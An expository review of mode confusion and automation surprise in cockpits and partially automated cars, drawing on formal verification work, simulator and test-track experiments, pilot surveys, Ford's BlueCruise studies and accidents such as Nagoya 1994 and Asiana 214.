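Checking the display helps an operator only if it distinguishes the states that matter. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann studied this question formally, and Rushby cites their example of an autopilot then in use whose interface could make it impossible to predict the effects of certain actions. Bredereke and Lankenau explain in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002) that Degani and colleagues model the machine and the user's mental model separately, combine them, and search the result for states that could cause confusion.

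The underlying test compares pairs of machine states. Two states may look the same on the display even though the same event takes the machine to a different mode from each. If the operator needs to tell those modes apart, the display is inadequate and the operator has to rely on memory, which fails when the machine changes state by itself.

If the MD-88's display showed only the pitch mode, VERT SPD would look the same whether the capture was armed or disarmed, but the aircraft would stop climbing at 5,000 feet in one case and climb past it in the other. The real display passes the test because a separate window shows whether the capture is armed. In the simulator, that window went blank a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel, too late for anyone to read it and stop the movement.

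### Defining the mismatch

Rushby's condition requires the pilot's expectation and the autopilot's state to match exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau, whose case study was a wheelchair that its user and software control jointly, give a definition that allows for gaps in a person's knowledge. They start from the rule that "the user must not be surprised". A user can be surprised when something happens that their mental model rules out, or when something it requires does not happen.

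Let *M* be the behaviour that the mental model allows and *R* the machine's behaviour as the user perceives it, both limited to what matters for safety. Each consists of event sequences and pairs (*s*, *X*), where *X* is a set of events that may fail to happen after the sequence *s*. There is no mode confusion if every sequence and every pair in *R* is also in *M*.

In the MD-88 case, *s* is the three events in the second table, and *X* contains levelling off at the selected altitude. This pair belongs to *R* but not to *M*, so it is mode confusion under the definition. The Bilbao landing has the same form, since the pilots pulled back and the nose did not rise. *R* also depends on the user's senses. The wheelchair's sensors can detect a wall behind it that the user probably can't see, so when the chair stops for the wall, it may seem to stop for no reason.

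Under this definition, a machine cannot surprise users who know that they cannot predict it. In the extreme case, a person who thinks the machine may do anything never experiences mode confusion, but would never notice a malfunction either.

*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) uses a formal logic to define what an operator knows. A snapshot of the world consists of the local states of the operator, the machine and the environment. The operator knows a fact if it is true in every possible snapshot that would look the same to the operator. For example, a driver whose brake-fluid warning light is off knows that the fluid is above the critical level, unless the light might be broken. Moses and Shamo combine what the interface shows with the inferences in the operator's mental model, and argue that a realistic treatment must limit how many inferences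 a person can make at once.

In these models, the operator's knowledge must be sound, meaning true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always tell when the system is behaving wrongly. The MD-88 captain's knowledge was unsound because he expected the aircraft to level off at 5,000 feet. An operator who thinks the system might do anything has sound but inadequate knowledge, because he can't recognize wrong behavior.

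### Features that invite confusion

Designers can also search for features that tend to cause trouble. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, use a list of six that Leveson and her colleagues had drawn up:

- ambiguous interfaces
- inconsistent behaviour
- indirect mode transitions, which the automation makes without a command from the operator
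- lack of appropriate feedback
- limits on the operator's authority
- unintended side effects

They applied the list to a descent controller that they had partly invented, using the MD-11's documentation as a guide. If the aircraft is still too fast 750 feet above the altitude at which a speed limit begins, the controller changes mode and stops the descent until the speed is 3 knots below the limit. This is an indirect transition, because the pilot did not command it. Feedback is also poor, because the display of active modes stays the same and the only sign of the change is a message on another screen. The controller is also inconsistent, since "ADD DRAG" means that the pilot must use the speed brakes, but "REDUCE DRAG" requires no action because the system adds thrust by itself if the speed drops further.

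The MD-88's change to ALT CAP is also an indirect transition, and Leveson and Palmer found the problem by looking for such transitions. Features on the list are not necessarily mistakes, since envelope protection limits the operator's authority on purpose and ALT CAP's smooth level-off is useful.

Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, automated part of this work for a driver-operated system. They found 52 transitions that violated at least one rule about how the interface communicates the system's state. They also found 23 that the specification left ambiguous, so two systems built from it could behave differently. Neither count measures how often drivers would misread the system.

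### Kinds of mismatch

Baxter, Besnard and Riley's *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit* classifies mismatches by whether they are real and whether the pilot has detected them, because a mismatch is more dangerous if nobody notices it.

| | Real: the pilot's mental model is wrong | Perceived: the pilot wrongly thinks there is a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The pilot needs to diagnose and fix it | A false alarm, which can become a real, undetected mismatch if the pilot acts on it |
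| Undetected | The pilot does not know that the situation is deteriorating | Impossible, because perceiving a mismatch means detecting it |

Baxter and colleagues want designers to prevent mismatches where possible and to make the rest obvious early. But a pilot who notices a mismatch may still misunderstand its cause. The MD-88 captain noticed the mismatch at 5,000 feet but said the capture "didn't arm", when it had armed and then disarmed. In 1994, an aircraft crashed at Nagoya even though its captain had noticed that it was in the wrong mode.

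Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, classifies conflicts by the stage at which the operator and the automation differ, which can be observation, interpretation or action. The false angle-of-attack readings near Pamplona created a conflict of observation. In the MD-88 simulator, the readings were correct, and the conflict was about what the autopilot would do next.

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, covers mismatches between any parts of a system, including its operators. In "scenario confusion", each part behaves correctly for the scenario it is following, but the parts are following different scenarios. His example is a 2001 incident at Kandahar, in which a GPS unit held the coordinates of a Taliban target. Replacing the battery reset the unit to navigation mode and changed the coordinates to the unit's own.

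*Sources of human-machine mismatch*, a page on Harel's website, applies the idea to operators. If the scenario is implicit, the machine cannot determine which of several possible scenarios is active. It may then fail to recognise an unexpected intention and "might not respond properly" to the operator's commands.

Harel's claim holds only where the right response depends on the operator's intention. It does not apply to an automatic brake, which can stop for an obstacle without information about what the driver intends. In the MD-88, a pilot turning the vertical speed wheel could intend either to climb faster to 5,000 feet or to keep climbing past it. Once ALT CAP had begun, the autopilot's rules produced an unlimited climb in both cases. A better design could have resolved the ambiguity by using the altitude window, where the captain had already entered 5,000 feet. Harel similarly proposes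 that designers make the scenario an explicit variable that every part of the system can check.

### The case for preventing the mismatch by design

If a machine has few modes, makes every transition visible and behaves predictably, the operator's mental model will usually be right, so having the machine estimate that model adds little. A good design helps every operator, and engineers can check its mode logic exhaustively before anyone uses it, whereas an estimate of an operator's beliefs has to be right for a particular person at a particular moment.

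Estimating the pilot's beliefs can also make the original problem worse. If a system's behavior depends on what it infers about the pilot, those inferences act as additional modes, which the pilot may not be able to see. Baxter and colleagues report that CASSY, an experimental cockpit assistant, correctly inferred pilots' intentions 94% of the time in trials. That is good for an adviser, but at that rate a system that acted on every inference would act wrongly about one time in 17.

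Mauro and colleagues raised the problem that complex airspace seems to need complex automation. Rushby's repairs offer a partial answer. The repaired autopilot still has ALT CAP, but apart from the ignored button, pilots no longer need to know about it. Designers can therefore keep some of the complexity if they stop it from affecting what the operator has to predict. Rushby also suggests measuring their success by the number of states in the simplest mental model that can keep track of the machine. If that model needs many states, the machine may be too complex for people to operate reliably.

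### Which mental model?

A designer who wants the machine to match the operator's mental model has to know that model. Rushby accepts that no one can read it directly. Analysts can reconstruct one from training materials, interviews or observation, but pilots may not use the model they learned in training. Rushby cites work by Denis Javaux and Peter Polson suggesting that people unconsciously drop the parts of a model they rarely need. Moses and Shamo point out that experience can add false beliefs, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that people use automation differently over time.

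Operators also differ. Some of the pilots Mauro and colleagues questioned could explain altitude capture and others could not, so a single mental model could not represent them all. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, observe that engineers can model machines because they design them, but a model of a person has to cover psychological and social factors that are hard to formalise.

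Rushby answers that the method is meant to find bad designs, not to describe how pilots think. If a plausible mental model leads to a surprise, designers can examine the specific sequence of events that produced it, however many pilots hold that model. This is a good defence of the method when the program finds errors, but not when it finds none. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe formal verification as a way to prove that "an appropriately scaled model of a system" has or lacks certain properties. A result with no errors therefore covers only the mental models that the analysts tried.

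Analysts can check the automation against several models of what an operator might believe about it. Rushby suggests using the account in the manual, a simplified version of the training material, and the model that a pilot might bring from another type of aircraft. Analysts can also represent more than beliefs about modes. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, use separate models of the operator's mission and tasks, the interface, the automation and the environment. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combine exhaustive search with simulation to find potential automation surprises early in design.

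Rushby's original method does not account for excessive demands on attention or the difficulty of recalling the right mental model. Bredereke and Lankenau cite a related objection by Hourizi and Johnson, who trace automation surprises to a "knowledge gap" in which pilots do not perceive enough to keep track of the mode. If they are right, a design can pass every check of its mode logic and still surprise a busy crew.

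These difficulties also affect systems that try to model the operator. If engineers cannot determine an operator's mental model with months of study, doing so in a few seconds will be hard for software. However, software has the advantage of being able to observe the particular person at the controls.

### Hazard analysis during design and operation

Mode logic is only one source of hazards. Many safety engineers use a broader framework, Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen without a broken component if the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits. In the associated method of hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts map who or what controls each process, identify control actions that would be unsafe in certain conditions, and derive constraints to prevent them.

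For the MD-88, one unsafe control action is to command an unlimited climb when the crew has clearance only to 5,000 feet. Analysts using STPA then look for ways this could happen, such as an error in a controller's process model, which is its picture of the system it controls. The pilot's mental model is a process model, so analysts can treat mode confusion and a faulty sensor estimate as the same kind of problem.

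Harel objects that STPA assumes engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. Operating conditions change, AI components change their behaviour, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so no team can list every unsafe action. In his extension, system-theoretic process design (STPD), designers define a limited set of scenarios and the states each part of the system should be in for each scenario. During operation, the system checks that its parts are in the right states for the active scenario. If it cannot identify the scenario with confidence, it allows only conservative actions.

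The Bilbao accident supports the criticism, because the designers had not foreseen the conditions that led to it. Defenders of STPA can reply that Harel's checks also depend on design work, since someone has to write the scenarios and transition rules in advance. Harel acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the quality of these scenarios and rules, and he keeps STPA as a step in his method. Engineers can also repeat STPA when conditions change and include a check during operation among its constraints. STPD does not solve the problem of defective sensors or software bugs, and Harel says it still needs formalisation and empirical validation.

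His strongest point is that a system can detect a departure from normal operation even if nobody predicted the cause. It then needs a response that is safe whatever the cause, and there may not be one. A slow-moving car can often stop, but at 50 feet above the runway at Bilbao, the cautious response to a stall was to lower the nose, and the cautious response to the approaching ground was to raise it.

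## Experiments with pilots and drivers, and what they report

Analysts can work out which mental models would leave an operator surprised by the automation, but they need evidence from pilots and drivers to know which ones people hold. Some researchers make the automation do something unexpected in a simulator or on a test track and record how people respond. Others ask pilots and drivers about surprises they have had.

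### What pilots knew about the flight management system

Many airliners have a flight management system (FMS), a set of computers that can fly a whole programmed route, including climbs and descents. Pilots type the route into a keyboard unit, or use a panel of knobs and buttons to select a mode and a target such as an altitude. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well 20 airline pilots understood the FMS of the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen of them had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their conversion training.

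Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded the pilot's actions and asked questions in quiet moments. Sarter and Woods chose the flight's events to target weak spots they had found in an earlier survey and in training sessions. The results therefore show what pilots misunderstand, but not how often those misunderstandings matter on an ordinary flight.

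Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but most had trouble with less common ones. Just before takeoff, for example, they had to explain how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine power, and below 64 knots it pushes the thrust levers back up to takeoff power if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step.

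Thirteen of those 16 did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. The other three understood it, including its mode changes, but failed to apply this knowledge to the abandoned takeoff. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning that a person can state a fact but doesn't use it when it is needed. The 16 pilots were only describing what they would do. In a real aircraft they might feel the levers move under their hands, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the movement would be ready to counter it.

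The pilots also had to say how they would leave approach mode after the autopilot had locked on to the radio beams that lead to the runway. Only three could name all three ways, and seven could name none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. If a controller needs an aircraft to turn away from traffic at low altitude, the crew has no time to find the right method by trial and error.

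At about 3,000 feet, the experimenters switched off the glideslope, the beam that gives the angle of descent. Its indications disappeared from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display.

Experience helped pilots operate the system. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and forgot to activate the mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks in the scenario. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots learn a few methods that work and stick to them, so they rarely run into the parts they don't understand. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Mauro and colleagues similarly found that flight experience made no measurable difference to how well pilots explained surprises.

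### Eyes on the obstacle

The pilots who missed the loss of the glideslope were looking in the right place, and drivers can make a similar mistake with an obstacle in plain view. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments in which researchers at Volvo Cars had 106 drivers supervise highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid.

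Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities. Still, 21 of the 76 drivers in the main comparison (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true rate for this staged event could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, compared drivers who crashed with those who did not. The study also had 76 participants and the same set-up, so these are probably the same people. The researchers timed each driver's surprised reaction, hands reaching the wheel, steering and braking. The drivers who crashed were generally later in all four. Because even their surprise came late, the time needed to grasp the wheel or move a foot to the brake cannot fully explain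 the delay.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had wrongly predicted what the car would do. This is an inference, since the recordings covered only where the drivers looked and how they moved. Some drivers may have thought that a garbage bag was safe to hit, and people on a test track may trust the organisers not to let them hit anything solid, so the crash rate could be lower on a public road. But even a much lower rate would undermine a design that assumes a driver watching the road will act in time.

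A system that monitors gaze would have rated these drivers attentive. Victor and colleagues therefore recommend either automation that does not rely on the driver or a design that leaves no doubt that the driver is in charge and the car is only assisting. Telling drivers this beforehand was not enough in their experiments, perhaps because half an hour of nearly faultless driving by the car led them to believe otherwise.

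### A failure without a warning

Drivers have little time to form expectations about a car in a half-hour session. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, had 45 people drive a 25-minute city commute five times over 9 to 13 days in a simulator with a hands-free Level 2 system. For 22 of the drivers, the system handled everything until the final failure. For the other 23, each drive included five situations that the system could not handle, such as certain left turns, and it gave a four-second warning before switching off. A camera system warned drivers in both groups if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any 30.

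About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, the system failed silently. A construction barricade blocked the lane, and a 10 km/h speed limit sign stood 50 metres before it. The system had obeyed road signs until then, but this time it neither slowed down nor changed lane, and the display still showed it as active. A driver travelling at 30 km/h had just under six seconds between the sign and the barricade.

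| | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Earlier limits with warnings (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barricade | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had already encountered the automation's limits also reacted sooner. If you picked one driver at random from each group, the odds would be about two to one that the driver with this experience reacted faster. The margin of error runs from barely better than even to about five to one.

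Nkusi and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, because drivers who have seen the system reach its limits keep a more realistic idea of what it can do. However, they tested the two groups in separate studies, one in spring and one in autumn 2024. The autumn drivers already trusted the system less before their first drive, when they had not yet encountered any of its limits. More of them also drove every day (35% against 14%). Some of the difference may therefore reflect who took part.

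If the explanation is right, it is a practical example of Bainbridge's final irony. Each announced limit reminds drivers that they may have to act, and a better system will remind them less often. In the group that met no limits, trust before each drive rose over the first few sessions. The share of time that drivers spent looking away from the road stayed at around 20%. Individual glances away seemed to get longer, but the researchers did not test that change statistically. The camera's rules may have kept the overall share steady while the drivers' habits changed.

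### Why hands on the wheel do not mean understanding

Many experiments measure takeover time, which usually runs from a warning to the driver's first action. In *Highly automated driving*, a study of a simulated Level 3 car, drivers had eight seconds after a warning to press a pedal, turn the steering wheel or push a button on it, any of which counted as regaining control. A driver who pushed the button after one second would have a very short takeover time, even without having seen the hazard.

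The physical part of a takeover is fairly easy to measure. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator test in which 32 people drove a partially automated car that reached the limit of its steering ability in a bend. The drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel, and none of them stayed in the lane. A car at 60 mph travels 32 to 47 metres in that time.

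A driver taking over from automation needs time to understand the situation, which can be longer or shorter than the time needed to move. Some of the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments crashed even though their hands were already on the wheel. A driver may also grab the wheel in alarm and steer before working out where the danger is. Rules that require hands on the wheel remove the delay in reaching for it but don't change the driver's expectations.

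Watching the road may not fully prepare a driver to steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues. Drivers with automatic steering looked ahead more than those who steered for themselves, but after taking over they were less stable and had less time to spare before a collision. When a person steers by hand, the eyes continuously guide the hands, and automatic steering interrupts that link. The effects can also last beyond the takeover. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) note in *Automation Aftereffects* that simulator studies have found delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres in manual driving after a period of automation.

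Reactions to a silent failure are harder to time because no warning marks the start. Nkusi and colleagues measured from the moment the car passed the speed limit sign. They assigned negative reaction times to drivers who had already intervened, and the longest time available before a collision to those who never did. These conventions are sensible, but a different starting point would give different averages. Researchers could learn more about drivers' understanding by also recording whether a driver's first action suits the hazard.

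The forensic study also tested whether drivers could correct the automation when it was wrong. In its second scenario, the emergency braking system braked for no reason. Drivers were supposed to be able to cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 could not. The researchers had given 16 of the drivers the kind of information found in real owner's manuals. Since only 16 drivers lacked this information, at least nine of those who had it must have failed.

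This result bears on whether to keep or remove an override. Most of these drivers could not cancel a false activation, so a designer who allows false activations because drivers can cancel them is making a doubtful assumption. The result may also mean that few drivers would cancel correct braking, but the study did not test their response to a real hazard.

### What simulators leave out

Nkusi and colleagues found that glances away from the road became shorter again in the fifth drive, before the failure, in the group that had encountered no limits. They suggest that people who knew it was their last session expected something unusual to happen. A driver on a familiar commute has no such clue, so responses on real roads could be slower. But the lack of danger in a simulator may make participants less careful than they would be in traffic, and the experiments do not establish which effect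 is larger.

Participants also spend little time with the systems. In *How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment on how early and late failures affect trust, 40 drivers each completed three experimental drives of about 15 minutes. Even the five drives in Munich added up to only about two hours with the system. An owner may use a system for months without seeing it fail, and none of the laboratory experiments covered here reproduced that. Participants can also differ from the people who own such cars. In Munich, 38 of the 45 drivers were men, and the average age was under 30.

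These experiments estimate how often people miss a failure staged by researchers. To estimate the risk of a crash, a designer also needs to know how often the system fails on real roads. A 28% crash rate would be alarming if drivers met such an obstacle every week, but much less so if they met one once in a lifetime.

### Pilots' accounts of being surprised

Surveys can cover years of normal operation. In the 1980s, Earl Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots about their automation. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that it still surprised them, and about 20% said they did not understand some of its modes and features. Sarter and Woods later gave the same statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and also asked them to describe the surprises. The results were broadly similar, but only 135 of the 887 pilots who were sent the survey replied. Pilots with a surprise to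 report may have been more likely to answer, so the descriptions are more useful than the percentages.

Many of the surprises involved vertical navigation, in which the FMS flies a programmed climb or descent. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at about 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to return to the planned path. The aircraft reached its maximum permitted speed and set off an alert at air traffic control. The computer acted on its stored data throughout, but the pilots had forgotten to update one entry and could not see the consequences until the aircraft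 failed to descend.

Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded, the same feature that caused trouble in the MD-88. Most often, the aircraft was climbing or descending too steeply in a mode that holds a set vertical speed. To protect the airspeed, the automation switched modes, which could change the rate of climb or descent dramatically.

The pilots also sent 54 reports about the computer rejecting their entries. The airline used three slightly different versions of the FMS software, and the procedure for entering an altitude restriction varied among them. A pilot's mental model that was accurate for one aircraft could be wrong for the next aircraft of the same type.

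Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews in 15 training sessions on the 737-300. The crews learned the basic procedures quickly, but in the later sessions they had the same kinds of difficulty as the pilots in the survey. This makes it less likely that the survey had attracted unusually confused pilots, but the problem could still be specific to that generation of Boeing cockpits. Sarter and Woods later collected reports of surprises from A320 pilots to find out whether a different design, which gave the automation more authority, led to similar difficulties.

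### Too much trust or too little knowledge

Researchers disagree about what causes automation surprises. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that reliable automation makes people complacent, so they trust it too much and stop checking it properly. Amy Rankin and colleagues proposed that pilots constantly try to fit what they see into their current understanding and are surprised when something no longer fits. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because complacent pilots need to pay more attention, while pilots with a faulty understanding need better knowledge and clearer displays.

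To compare these explanations, de Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, surveyed 200 airline pilots, recruited mainly through Dutch pilots' organisations and briefings. The pilots flew Boeing, Airbus, Embraer and Fokker aircraft, so surprises are not confined to one manufacturer. By the survey's estimate, each pilot had about three surprises a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights at the median of 28 flights a month. About 90% of the events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage.

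According to de Boer and Dekker, the complacency explanation predicts that a surprise will sharply reduce trust, that pilots will often need an alert or a colleague to point out the problem, and that excessive trust will be a leading cause. The pilots' answers seemed to contradict all three predictions. Of the 180 pilots who described an event, 59% said their trust had not changed, and only 9% reported a large reduction. Among those who said how they discovered the problem, 89% noticed it themselves, 7% received an alert and 5% heard about it from the other pilot. Pilots named excessive trust as a cause in only 38 cases.

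These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The questionnaire asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so it captured only events they had noticed, while complacency would be most likely to produce events that nobody noticed. Stable trust is also compatible with complacency, since a pilot who has seen the system work on thousands of flights has little reason to change their opinion after one odd event.

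Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause of 63% of the events, more than any other cause. De Boer and Dekker argue that aircraft systems are so reliable that most of these malfunctions were probably normal behaviour, so they count these answers as a lack of understanding. That is plausible, but it replaces the pilots' explanation with the researchers' own. They also report the 38 mentions of excessive trust as 12%, which is a share of all 315 reasons given. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21%, slightly more than the 19% they report for a lack of knowledge about aircraft systems, if that 19% is also a share of events. In a separate question about surprises in general, pilots rated lack of knowledge as only slightly more frequent than excessive trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

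The experiments better support the view that attention alone is not enough, because the pilots who missed the lost glideslope and the drivers who hit the obstacle were looking at what they needed to see. Both explanations can still apply to the same person. A driver who knows the system's limits may stop taking them seriously after enough trouble-free driving.

If faulty understanding is a major cause, training is an obvious remedy. Pilots learning the Airbus A350, for example, start with manual flight and then add the automatic systems in stages. But the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry, has warned against relying on training alone. De Boer and Dekker quote its statement about pilots' errors with these systems: "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training". The team concluded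 that the systems were so complex that other measures were also needed.

### What drivers misunderstand, and what Ford found

Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) covers a poll, paid for by the brake manufacturer Brembo, of more than 1,000 road transport specialists in ten countries. Thirty percent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The poll did not measure what drivers themselves believe.

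Owners' complaints come more directly from drivers but are harder to interpret. By early 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise or Ford's other automated driving features. Ford said about three dozen involved crashes, nine of them with hands-free BlueCruise. A complaint records what the owner thinks happened, which may be wrong. The driver of an F-150 that crashed on an exit ramp, for example, blamed the cruise control, but Ford said it had been off. Complaints also miss drivers who misunderstand a system but have not yet been in a situation that exposes the mistake.

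Ford tested drivers' understanding while developing BlueCruise. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* described confidential presentations from 2018 and 2019, which Ford had given to NHTSA for an investigation. In the 2018 study, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, on a Michigan highway. If the car drifted out of its lane, the driver was supposed to steer it back, but one in four believed Super Cruise would do so. Eighty percent missed the first warning to take control, a flashing green light, although they noticed later ones.

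The 2019 study tested Ford's own system, then still in development, on Highway 101 in California. More than half of the drivers failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control. Sixty percent thought the car would return to its lane by itself if it drifted out. When Ford simulated an event that required the driver to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it had improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts before releasing BlueCruise in 2021. It said that nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the system's critical parts after one drive, and that neither customer feedback nor its own research had since shown signs of confusion. It also said its technology is safer than unassisted driving when drivers pay attention. General Motors said the 2018 results did not reflect its current system or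 how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

Both companies have a fair point about the age of the evidence. The studies tested early or unfinished designs, mostly on people new to them, and manufacturers run such studies to find problems they can fix. The results show that Ford knew about these misunderstandings before the launch, but not how many BlueCruise drivers share them today. The belief that the car will steer itself back is more worrying than trouble with a button, because it gives drivers a reason to wait when the car leaves its lane.

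Ford's answer depends on what it counted as understanding in its tests. The pilots who could describe the autothrottle but forgot to disconnect it might have passed a test of knowledge, and the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments had heard about the system's limits before they crashed. A convincing test would check whether drivers who have used the car long enough to relax still act correctly when it responds incorrectly. It would also need to cover limits missing from the owner's manual, such as the Mach-E's 65 mph threshold for stationary vehicles.

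## Aircraft accidents in which crew and automation worked against each other

A crew that misreads its autopilot in a simulator may climb past an altitude without harm. Close to the ground, the same kind of error can leave the pilot and the computer moving the controls in opposite directions. In the cases below, the automation mostly did what its designers intended, but the crews believed it was doing something else or that they could safely work against it. The Air France 447 accident was different because the airspeed readings failed.

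### Pushing down while the autopilot trimmed up

The tail of an Airbus A310 or A300 controls pitch in two ways. The control column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the rear edge of the tailplane. The whole tailplane, or stabiliser, can also tilt, more slowly but with a stronger effect. The autopilot tilts it to relieve the elevators of any steady load, which pilots call trimming.

On 11 February 1991, an Interflug A310 with 109 people on board was approaching Moscow on autopilot when the controller told the crew to abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The pilots pressed the go-around buttons and the autopilot began a normal climb. After 41 seconds the captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the column forward, believing that this would disconnect the autopilot. In go-around mode, however, the autopilot stayed engaged and tilted the stabiliser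 nose-up, countering his input.

The same conflict developed at Nagoya on 26 April 1994, when the first officer of a China Airlines A300 was flying an approach by hand. According to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), he accidentally activated the go-around lever, which increased thrust and changed the mode of the flight director, the display that shows pilots which way to steer. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the aircraft rose above its approach path and he pushed the column forward to descend. The crew then engaged the autopilot while go-around mode was still active, and the autopilot moved the stabiliser towards its nose-up limit to compensate for the push.

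A little algebra shows why pushing harder made things worse. Let *e* be the nose-down effect of the pilot's push, *s* the nose-up effect of the stabiliser and *q* the net nose-up effect that the autopilot is trying to achieve. It tilts the stabiliser until *s* − *e* = *q*, so *s* = *q* + *e*. Each extra bit of push adds the same amount of nose-up trim. If the pilot then lets go, *e* drops to zero but the stabiliser can't move back at once, and the net effect jumps from *q* to *q* + *e*. That is more than the autopilot would have commanded if nobody had touched the column. (The sketch leaves out speed and thrust, which also affect pitch.)

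The A310 climbed almost vertically, stalled at 5,580 feet and dived to 1,487 feet. It stalled four times in about six minutes. The pilots then reduced thrust, changed the trim (apparently by accident) and regained control. Nobody was hurt. At Nagoya the A300 also pitched up and stalled, but it had far less height to recover, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

The two crews seem to have made different mistakes. The Interflug captain thought he had disconnected the autopilot. The captain at Nagoya had noticed that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* reports that the crew tried to override the autopilot by hand instead of disengaging the mode. That crew apparently believed a pilot could overpower the autopilot, and a sensor on the control column would not distinguish this mistake from the Interflug captain's.

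A system could not have inferred from that force alone which belief the pilot held, or whether the pilot's plan was better than its own. But a strong push lasting several seconds against the autopilot's command is good evidence of a conflict, and the system should stop trimming against the pilot and warn the crew whichever belief the pilot holds. The main difficulty is unintentional force, from a knee or a pilot slumped over the column. Disconnecting the autopilot would then leave nobody flying the aircraft. A designer can require a large and lasting force before the autopilot disconnects, or have the system only freeze the stabiliser and sound a warning, which does little harm if the force is accidental.

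The response also has to come early. On the Interflug aircraft, sustained force did disconnect the autopilot once it had reached its selected altitude. By then the stabiliser was already far out of position, and the pilots did not notice the disconnection.

Before the Nagoya accident, Airbus had offered airlines a modification that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard on the column in go-around mode. China Airlines had not yet fitted it to the accident aircraft, and regulators made it mandatory afterwards. The Japanese investigators criticised the design of the flight-control computers as well as the crew's actions and training. Pilots can still misunderstand go-around mode with the modification fitted, but doing so is much less dangerous.

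### An autothrottle that gave way unnoticed

An autopilot that yields to the pilot can also be dangerous if the pilot doesn't know it has yielded. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died.

NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the crew lost automatic speed control. The aircraft was too high on a visual approach, and the pilot flying, a captain in training on the 777, selected flight level change mode to descend faster. The autopilot started to climb instead, because the aircraft was below the altitude selected on the panel. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This override switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

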